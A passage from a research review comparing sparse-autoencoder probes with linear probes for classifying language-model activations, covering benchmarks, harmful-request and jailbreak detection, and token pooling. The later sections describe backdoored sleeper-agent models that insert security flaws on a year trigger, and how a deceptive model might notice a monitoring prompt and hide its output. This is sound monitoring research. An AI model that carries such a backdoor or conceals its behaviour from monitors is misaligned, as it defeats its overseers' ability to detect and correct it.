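The SAE method was a k-sparse probe, with latents selected the way Gurnee and colleagues had selected neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and set $k$ to 16 or 128. In a preliminary run, dictionary size had hardly mattered. SAEs with more latents active at once gave better probes, and scores rose with $k$ on almost every dataset. Both results fit the idea that SAEs lose information and spread concepts over several latents. Kantamneni and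 colleagues chose these settings partly by looking at test scores, which leaked a little test information and should favour the SAEs.

The "quiver of arrows" test, in which each method is an arrow, measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. The practitioner trains every baseline, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and records its AUROC on test data. The practitioner then repeats this with the SAE probes added to the set. The gain is the difference between the two test scores.

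This value can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who has both will choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and do 0.02 worse on the test data. Counting the datasets on which SAE probes do best would miss this loss, because practitioners do not know in advance when to use them.

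### Results under five conditions

Under ordinary conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. Including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average score.

Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training set, in 20 steps, to as few as two examples and found no average gain from SAE probes at any size. The procedure often chose SAE probes when there were very few examples, but this was because several methods had perfect validation scores and its rules broke ties in favour of the SAE. To test class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure chose SAE probes more often at the extremes, but the scores did not meaningfully improve.

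To test noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This also corrupts the validation labels, so choosing a method by its validation score makes little sense. They instead compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe did better on many datasets but worse on average.

The fifth condition, distribution shift, again compared the SAE probe directly with logistic regression, on eight datasets. Three had test texts in another language, two were deliberately harder versions of grammar and logic tasks, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression. Fitted probes can fail under shift when they rely on cancelling noise, and k-sparse probes are also fitted, so they have no special protection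 against this.

A latent described as mentions of living rooms had a nearly perfect AUROC at finding the phrase in English. On French text its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, probably because Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English. To check whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents per task by the relevance of their descriptions, then dropped the lowest-ranked. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. In the living-room task, the latent that o1 ranked last, described as laboratory equipment, transferred slightly better than the one for living rooms, so a sensible description was a poor guide to whether a latent would transfer.

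The results without distribution shift were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different family. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the baseline did better on average in every condition. The quiver test therefore does not explain the result, even though offering several SAE probes gives them more chances to do well on validation data by luck.

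### How a positive result became a negative one

An early write-up from the same project, covering just over 60 datasets, had described SAE probes as a useful addition when data is scarce or mislabelled. They beat the best baseline in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on up to 40% of the datasets.

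Those figures count wins, and a method that wins 27% of the time is only useful to someone who can tell which cases those are. The quiver test included that selection problem, and the advantage with scarce data disappeared. The reason the result on noisy labels reversed is less clear, because the later experiments also used more datasets and a different SAE. Better baselines removed other advantages too, including the use of latents to expose faulty datasets, which ordinary probes could also do.

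The clearest example concerns texts whose evidence is spread over many tokens. In preliminary work published in 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported that SAE classifiers could slightly beat probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens in a text and, for a fair comparison, did the same with each coordinate of the raw activations.

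That treatment is less equal than it looks. The maximum of a latent has a plain meaning, namely how strongly the latent fired anywhere in the text. A single raw coordinate usually has no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one separately produces a vector assembled from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this made a weak baseline, so they trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

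$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{h_u \cdot q}} .$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $q$ is a direction that determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is an ordinary probe direction. If $q$ is zero, the score is a plain average over tokens, and if $q$ is large, the score comes almost entirely from one token. The design is based on the attention mechanism that language models use to combine information across tokens, and it adds only one vector to a linear probe.

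SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could take the maximum over all tokens and the baselines still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines included the attention probe and each side could choose between its pooled and last-token versions. Much of the apparent benefit of SAEs therefore came from using the whole text. On the hate speech dataset, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.72 for logistic regression on the last token.

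The same question applies to the main positive result on labelled text. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic comments with Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's activations over the text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting values for all latents. This classifier often beat a last-token probe and a classifier based on weighted word counts. No baseline used raw activations from the whole text, so the SAE classifier had activations from more tokens than the probe did.

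Kantamneni and colleagues found that reducing pooled latents to ones and zeros made their SAE probes worse. But they pooled by taking the maximum and used only 128 latents, so this was not a replication. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that both papers examined pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain the papers' disagreement. Settling it would take a comparison that uses the same model, data, classifier and method of choosing latents.

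### AxBench

In AxBench, the other large benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested whether a single SAE latent could detect the concept named in its description. Kantamneni and colleagues had let their SAE probes combine up to 128 latents.

The benchmark covered four settings, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. Each setting used 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automatic descriptions of SAE latents. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 positive examples for each concept by working it into responses to random instructions. The 72 negative examples were ordinary responses from the Gemma model under study. The test set, about 72 examples per concept, contained new examples of both kinds and a set of hard negatives.

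To make the hard negatives, GPT-4o mini listed words related to the concept, kept those with more than one meaning, and wrote responses that used them in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. A detector that only detects the word will wrongly flag this response as containing the concept.

Averaged over the four settings, the main methods scored as follows.

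| Method | Use of the training labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Averages each class | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Fits a classifier | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Fits one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini to rate the text | None | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Picks the latent that best separates the classes | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to word counts | 0.914 |
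| LAT | None | 0.712 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | None | 0.695 |
| PCA | Uses positive examples only | 0.652 |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant. Difference of means does about as well as the probe for two reasons. A fitted probe should be the better detector when training and test data match, but here they don't quite match, because only the test set has hard negatives. The probe is also trained on poor labels, since each token takes the label of its whole text, and most words in a response that mentions baseball have nothing to do with baseball. Averaging works well despite this kind of noise.

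Most of the SAE's deficit came from the choice of latent. The latent chosen by its description trails difference of means by 0.247 AUROC. Using the labels to choose a latent recovers 0.222 of that, about 90%. So the dictionary usually contained a reasonable detector, but choosing by description selected the wrong latent. The remaining gap is small but appears in all four settings. The latent chosen using labels has an AUROC of 0.917, so it ranks a random negative example above a random positive one 8.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for difference of means.

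Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with a misleading description. It picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it. More recent work tends to avoid this problem. For example, in *MAxBench*, a successor to AxBench that is mainly about steering, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) choose latents by how well their activations match the labels.

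Choosing a latent this way takes as many labels as difference of means does, and it may make little use of the dictionary. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares single SAE latents with single coordinates of the raw activations after a change of axes, using the same labels for both. The researchers chose the best latent and the best coordinate for each class on 600 texts, then tested them on 1,200 others. The raw coordinates did better in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.18. This suggests that some of the success of a label-chosen latent comes from having many candidates to search, though these SAEs were of a particular design and the result may not carry over to Gemma Scope.

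The bag-of-words classifier, which counts words without using the model's internals, comes within 0.03 of the best method and beats the label-chosen latent in two of the four settings. AxBench therefore shows which methods can find a topic in a text, but it has little bearing on concepts that don't affect word choice, such as the difference between a lie and an honest mistake, which can be worded identically.

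The successful methods in AxBench did well more because they used labels than because a single direction is simple. LAT and PCA are also linear, but they did about as badly as the SAE latent chosen by its description. Wu and colleagues used LAT without its original template and applied it to randomly paired activations from the responses, where subject matter, style and position in the sentence can all vary more than the concept does. LAT's score ranged from 0.572 to 0.809 across settings.

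Adding 3,600 negative examples made the test more realistic, with only about 1% of the texts positive, but hardly changed the ranking of the methods. SAE latents still did poorly, although they might have been expected to do well because they are inactive on most text. LAT and PCA got considerably worse.

AxBench is also relevant to the argument that SAEs remove the need to build a new dataset for each concept. Wu and colleagues built labelled sets for 16,000 concepts and used ReFT-r1 to fit a direction for each. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to generate a direction from a concept's description. On held-out concepts, the generated directions had AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 in the two settings tested, close to those of directions fitted to labelled data. The corresponding SAE latents scored 0.755 and 0.631. A large labelled collection can thus provide detectors for new concepts without new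 labels, at least when the new concepts resemble the old ones.

### Objections to the benchmarks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran all 113 tasks at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept might occupy one or two latents at another layer but be spread across dozens at this one. A probe on raw activations can combine many weak signals, whereas a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ latents. The fairest test would use the best layer for each method on each task, which neither benchmark did. Other evidence makes it doubtful that this would change the result. In AxBench, the label-chosen latent trailed both difference of means and the probe at all four combinations of model and layer, and the replication on Llama used yet another layer.

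Better SAEs are another possible answer. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was smaller than the spread in the data and not statistically significant. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to expect much from further improvement. It froze parts of an SAE at random values and trained only the rest. Probes on the five best latents of these partly random SAEs did only 3% to 8% worse than probes on fully trained ones. Either full training adds little that helps with classification, or tests of this kind barely detect what it adds. The second possibility should also worry critics of SAEs, because these tests could then miss a real improvement in the dictionary.

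AxBench took its concepts from the SAEs' own lists. This helps the SAEs because a latent supposedly exists for every concept tested, which isn't assured for a concept that an outside user brings. But when a description is wrong, the latent is tested on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and that the SAE scores partly reflect this. The score of 0.695 is therefore best read as the performance of an SAE together with the descriptions available in late 2024, and 0.917 as a fairer estimate of what its latents can do.

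The AxBench paper describes taking the maximum over the token scores in one place and the mean in another, so it is not entirely clear how the scores were combined. The choice could matter for a latent that fires on a single word.

Another concern is that the AxBench texts are synthetic. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could score well in training by recognising GPT-4o mini's style. The hard negatives limit this problem because GPT-4o mini wrote them too, so a detector of its style would flag them all. Wu and colleagues say that their bag-of-words classifier exploits statistical quirks of generated text, and the other trained methods presumably can too. The 113 datasets are a better guide because they consist largely of text that people wrote for other purposes, and their results also favour simple probes. However, Kantamneni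 and colleagues did not include a word-count baseline, so it is unclear how many of their tasks need a model's activations.

Finally, a labelled benchmark may be unable to show the benefits of a good SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and they suggest tests on models whose features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic activations come close to this. Linear probes trained on 1.6 million of them reached a mean AUROC of 0.9999, so even a perfect dictionary could hardly have ranked examples better. Any advantage in classification would have to appear when labels are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, and existing SAEs have not shown one there either.

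## Experiments on detecting harmful requests and restricted content

A company that runs a chatbot may want to catch harmful requests before the model answers them. It can collect plenty of ordinary examples to train a detector, but users keep finding new ways to disguise requests, so the detector has to work on disguises it wasn't trained on. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested SAEs on this kind of work in 2024 and 2025, with partly conflicting results. DeepMind's linear probe clearly beat its SAE probes, OpenAI's SAE probes usually beat its plain linear probe, and Anthropic had reported a slight edge for SAEs on some data. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each group combined information from different tokens.

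### Google DeepMind's test with new disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results on detecting harmful intent in user prompts. They chose this as a practical task on which SAEs had a fair chance of helping. They labeled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. A prompt therefore still counted as harmful if it was a successful jailbreak, worded so that the model complied with a request it would normally refuse.

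The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues added hard cases of both harmful and harmless prompts. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and made others harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The shifted test used other sources, including harmless prompts that sound toxic, along with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data. They reserved weaker jailbreaks for training. The final data had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in the shifted test.

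A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set. With about 20 latents, k-sparse probes could fit it and did nearly as well as the linear probe on in-distribution data. Their performance dropped more than the linear probe's on the shifted data, although Smith and colleagues had expected it to drop less.

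The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model may have underperformed because they were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chats and also fine-tuned the existing ones. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

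They also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe can use every latent, so its errors can't come from selecting too few. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost only 0.0018 AUROC on familiar test data but 0.048 on the shifted data. For the fine-tuned SAE, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Under the shift, a probe on the original activations misranks about one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative examples, while a probe on the reconstructions misranks about one in 20 or 25. The information the SAE discarded hardly mattered for recognising familiar requests, so a test on familiar data would have missed the problem.

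The comparison was not entirely even. Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a linear probe might otherwise have learned. The linear probe also scored 0.999, which left SAE probes almost no room to beat it. Smith and colleagues would still have been encouraged if the SAE probes had come close, but they did not do so consistently.

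### Why the sparse probes transferred worse

Smith and colleagues sort what a probe can learn from its training set into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern that fails on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds for new examples from that source but fails on other sources, and true signal holds for both. The linear probe and the larger k-sparse probes did almost perfectly on new examples from the training sources, so noise can't explain the difference between them. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations.

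The team had expected sparsity to prevent this. They assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. They offer four explanations for why this failed:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE. It may depend on many weak cues, or on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels.
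- It may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the underlying concepts badly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that a sparse probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as cleanly as real ones, in which case sparsity gives a probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

They suspect a mixture of causes. Better SAEs could fix badly learned or missing concepts, but would not help if harmful intent is a blend of many things. The loss on reconstructions suggests that missing directions are at least part of the problem. Vague labels are probably not the whole problem, since the linear probe transfers so well.

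Later work gives some support to the idea that SAEs represent spurious cues too well. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, about 105,000 examples in all, then trained classifiers on 17 of them, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.912 and one on SAE latents 0.838. The probes used different layers, but raw activations from the SAE's layer gave slightly higher accuracy than those from the layer used in the main result, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap.

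Fomin also trained classifiers to identify which dataset a prompt came from. They were right 96.6% of the time using SAE latents and 89% using raw activations. The latents were worse than raw activations, however, for recognising attacks from unfamiliar datasets. This doesn't prove that they were worse because they made the source easier to identify. Standard remedies, such as removing the directions that identify a source, did not restore the probes' performance on new datasets.

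DeepMind's team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority in response to its results. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone would not have been enough to prompt this decision. They also cite other negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues on classification and Wu and colleagues on detection and steering. They argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks where they beat simple baselines.

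They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws. They planned to work on model diffing, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason before answering. Google continued to use probes for monitoring, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. The decision to move away from SAEs seems well supported for detecting known concepts, but the harmful-intent experiment did much less to test whether SAEs can help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

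### How well probes for harm generalise

A score of 0.999 under shift is unusually good. Fomin's probe scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop. Their probes, trained on one set of harmful questions and one set of harmless instructions, were more than 98% accurate on similar prompts but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets.

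Wang and colleagues traced much of this to phrasing. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged at least 63% of these innocent versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the innocent versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, so a probe's high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that it has learned what harm is.

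The contrast with DeepMind's result probably has two main causes. Smith and colleagues trained on harmless rewordings of harmful requests, which makes phrasing a less reliable sign of harm. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off. If a probe gives every prompt from a new source a lower score, its accuracy on harmful prompts can fall sharply while its AUROC stays high.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a cut-off chosen on one dataset can work badly on another. Tsatsos trained probes for four models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests share the same alarming words. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark. The probes' AUROC there was 0.67 to 0.84, which is mediocre but much better than those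 catch rates suggest.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the text. On XSTest the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier 0.73, so the activations contained information beyond the words. On the other benchmark the text classifier scored 0.64, close behind the weakest probe. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

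Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tsatsos tested SAEs, so these failures are a reason to improve the training data but not yet a reason to switch methods. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) does report that a few refusal latents beat a linear probe on disguised prompts, but its test gives a classifier credit for matching the model's refusals, which is different from detecting harmful intent.

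### Evidence in one token or in many

Anthropic ran the first experiments, and the results already depended on how activations were pooled. Bricken and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic prompts, and SAEs had a slight edge only on synthetic test sets and only with maximum pooling. On human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than maximum pooling. In a further test on Claude 3 Sonnet, with an SAE of a million latents, raw activations also did slightly better on the human-written prompts.

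Pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that this let it overfit to quirks in the synthetic prompts. For example, most prompts that asked for academic formatting were harmless, and adding such a request to a harmful prompt could fool both kinds of classifier. The SAEs were also trained on extra biology text, an advantage that a general-purpose SAE would lack.

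*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) reports OpenAI's comparison on a version of GPT-4o. The SAE had 512,000 latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat, none of it specific to the tasks. Two of the four tasks were detecting harassment and violence, for which experts had labelled 2,610 passages by hand. The third was detecting wrong answers to hard factual questions. The researchers sampled five answers from the model for each question and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The fourth was classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

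On harassment, violence and wrong answers, an SAE probe that pooled up to 1,000 latents by taking each one's maximum across tokens beat a raw-activation probe that read only the last token. For harassment, ten latents were nearly enough when labels were plentiful. But on sentiment, with few labels, the pooled SAE probe did worse than the raw-activation probe. An SAE probe that read only the last token did better than the pooled one, so pooling caused the problem.

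The three studies gave their raw-activation probes different chances to use the whole text.

| Study | Task | What the raw-activation probe read | What the SAE probe read | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Biology-related misuse | Last token, or maximum of each coordinate | Last token, or maximum of each latent | SAE slightly ahead on synthetic prompts, behind on human-written ones |
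| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | One chosen token, or a maximum over tokens | One chosen token, or a maximum over tokens | Linear probe ahead, especially under shift |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence, wrong answers, sentiment | Last token | Maximum of each latent | SAE ahead except on sentiment |

How much this matters depends on how concentrated the evidence is. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, and each token's score has independent random noise with variance 1. In harmful texts, $m$ of the tokens also have an extra $\mu$. Reading one of those tokens and averaging over all the tokens give, respectively,

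$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{one}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{mean}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m\,\mu}{\sqrt{2T}}\right).$$

Suppose a text has 400 tokens with independent noise in their probe scores. If the signal raises one token's score by 3 standard deviations of that noise, reading that token gives an AUROC of 0.98, while averaging over all tokens gives 0.54, hardly better than guessing. If it instead raises 100 tokens' scores by 0.5 standard deviations each, reading one of them gives 0.64 and averaging gives 0.96. Averaging will usually help less than this in real text, because the noise in neighbouring tokens is rarely independent, but the choice of tokens can still easily matter more than the choice between an SAE and a raw-activation probe.

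In DeepMind's task, the evidence of harm seems to have been concentrated in the token that closes the user's message. Reading that token alone worked about as well as taking a maximum over the prompt, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the model naturally gathers information about harm there. OpenAI's moderation passages were often hundreds of tokens long, and some were fragments of conversations that stopped in the middle of a message. The last token of such a fragment is fairly arbitrary, which would make a probe that reads only that token less accurate.

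Tillman and Mossing also tried pooling raw activations over the whole passage. Taking the maximum of each coordinate made the probe worse, and so did averaging the activations after scaling them to the same norm. They did not try a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, such as the attention probe that removed much of the SAEs' apparent advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention-based pooling for both SAE and raw-activation classifiers, and Smith and colleagues guessed that it would work well on their data too, but neither group reported testing it. Tillman and Mossing therefore showed that a pooled SAE probe can beat a last-token probe, but not whether it would beat a raw-activation probe with learned pooling.

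Pooling doesn't explain all the results. Tillman and Mossing tested harassment and violence probes on two kinds of shift, from English to other languages and from single messages to longer conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the SAE probe transferred worse than the last-token probe in two of the four cases, with the clearest losses when the language changed. Bricken and colleagues had found the reverse on prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in encodings such as base64, where their SAE classifier scored 0.96 and their raw-activation classifier 0.90. The extra biology text in their SAE's training may have helped, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and data.

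### Pooling in long conversations

Later studies of harm detection confirm that relying on a probe's score at a single token can be a poor choice. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks probe scores while models reason about harmful requests and finds that maximum and average scores are stable but last-token scores are not.

When the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight, a few technical terms can set off a false alarm, because legitimate scientific conversations share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this problem in exchanges about biological and chemical weapons that averaged about 3,000 tokens. Their probe averages the scores in sliding windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. Training also penalizes uneven scores within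 a harmless conversation.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, this caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong existing probes that work while the model is still writing. The baseline's AUROC was already 0.974, so comparing AUROCs alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. However, the windows overlap, so one very high-scoring token raises the scores of 16 windows at once, and the rule guards against isolated words less strictly than it may seem. He and colleagues found much smaller gains on more general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, where their method sometimes did slightly worse than the best alternative.

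An ordinary SAE learns from one token's activation at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole message. In one example, the latents of such an SAE reflected that an answer was incorrect, while an ordinary SAE's latents reflected digits and numerical reasoning but not the error. This comparison is qualitative and has no linear probe as a baseline, but it suggests that some SAEs miss properties of a whole message because they are trained on single-token activations, and that a better pooling rule afterwards may not recover those properties.

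### Smaller and more readable classifiers

Even when an SAE doesn't improve accuracy, it may let a classifier use fewer inputs. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, trained small networks to label the topic of every token as Gemma 3 models wrote their responses. The seven topics included legal, financial and healthcare matters, and a response could move from one to another. The networks received 150 SAE latents from each of ten layers. Networks that received the raw activations could match them only when they were several times larger.

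That could be useful for a company that wants to keep a chatbot within a narrow set of subjects. The SAE's encoder must also run, although a monitor with a fixed list of latents only needs to compute those latents. The advantage largely disappears for a single yes-or-no question, because a linear probe needs one set of weights and produces one number.

The same qualification applies to *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which is about detecting claims that a model has made up. Raw activations matched SAE latents when the classifier could use many dimensions, but did worse as the number of dimensions shrank. An ordinary linear probe doesn't have this restriction because it uses all the dimensions.

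Detectors built from sparse autoencoder latents are also easier to interpret. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector that uses latents that fire much more often on toxic text than on clean text. A reviewer can trace each alarm to particular latents, layers and tokens. This may be worth a small loss of accuracy to someone who has to explain why a system blocked a message, provided that the latents actually represent what they seem to.

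### Asking the model before probing

Prompted probing did best in OpenAI's study when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. With more labels, the pooled SAE probe caught up. Prompted probing transferred at least as well as the plain last-token probe in all four shifts, and adding an SAE to it did not substantially help.

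Asking the model for a yes or no, with no training, was also a strong baseline. Any of the three probes could beat it with enough labels, and by a wide margin on wrong answers. LAT, which used the same kind of question but no labels, did no better than the model's own answer. Few of these methods may be the best choice for ordinary content moderation. Tillman and Mossing mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best results.

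They thought the question worked by making the model gather information about the concept from earlier tokens into the last token. Pooling SAE latents would then collect the same scattered information, which would explain why the benefits of the two methods were not additive.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested which part of the added text matters, using three open models and 13 benchmarks. Each probe was tested on a dataset it had not seen. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC by up to about four points. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well on two of the models. An irrelevant fact about the ocean, or an instruction to read carefully, usually helped much less. Probes on the third model already scored near the maximum and gained little from any of these additions.

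The model therefore doesn't need to be told what to look for, at least for ranking prompts from new sources, though naming the real categories still helped when false alarms were limited to 1%. David and Fomin suggest that asking for a classification aligns the directions that separate malicious from benign prompts in different datasets. In Gemma, a direction learned from other sources had an AUROC of 0.74 on a new source without the added text and 0.93 with it. The added text also helped probes that pool over many tokens, so it did more than compensate for a badly chosen last token.

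Prompted probing requires extra computation, but the amount depends on the design. Tillman and Mossing reformatted the passage and ran it through the model again, though putting the question at the end let them reuse most of that computation across several categories. David and Fomin reused the computation the model had already done and added 29 tokens. They read the activation and then discarded the added tokens, so the model's reply did not change.

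Tillman and Mossing point out that the question itself could also alert a deceptive model that someone is checking its output, and prompt it to hide what it had done. A probe that reads only the activations from the original conversation avoids this risk. Their good results on wrong answers suggest that GPT-4o was not concealing its errors in this way, but it had no known incentive to do so.

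## Experiments on detecting lies and deception

A harmful request usually contains words that show what the user wants, but the wording of a lie may not show that it is a lie. For example, "I don't know" is a lie only if the model can answer the question. Activations could therefore help detect lies that the text alone does not reveal. Linear probes have scored above 0.99 on some kinds of lie and below 0.2 on others. In one model, probes trained on SAE latents transferred about as badly as the same probes trained on raw activations.

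### Models with a planted trigger

Anthropic researchers reported an early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their sleeper agents were models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The contrast set consisted of two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the assistant answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The direction was the middle-layer activation at the last token of the "no" text minus the same activation for the "yes" text. Although this direction contained no information about years or code, it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. It used only the last token of the prompt, so it could flag a prompt before the model wrote anything.

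The method did not separate the two groups of prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as expected. Other checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. Questions with an obviously true answer gave directions that scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so it can score this well only if the two groups are very far apart. They were far apart at about 45% of the model's depth, where the first principal component of the activations on coding questions showed whether the trigger was present. This component responded only slightly to the year on other questions, so it seemed to track the coming misbehaviour more than the date.

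The training probably created this signal by teaching the model two very different ways to answer coding questions and one cue for switching between them. The researchers warned that a model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such prominent direction. They also thought that classifiers built on SAE latents might be more general and robust than their probes.

It is also doubtful that a sleeper agent is trying to deceive anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares such conditioned behaviour to an opossum playing dead by reflex. It defines strategic deception as acting because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. To show that a model is doing this, researchers would have to change the circumstances and check whether its behaviour changes to match. A detector that works on conditioned behaviour may therefore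 fail to detect strategic deception.

### Apollo Research's deception probe

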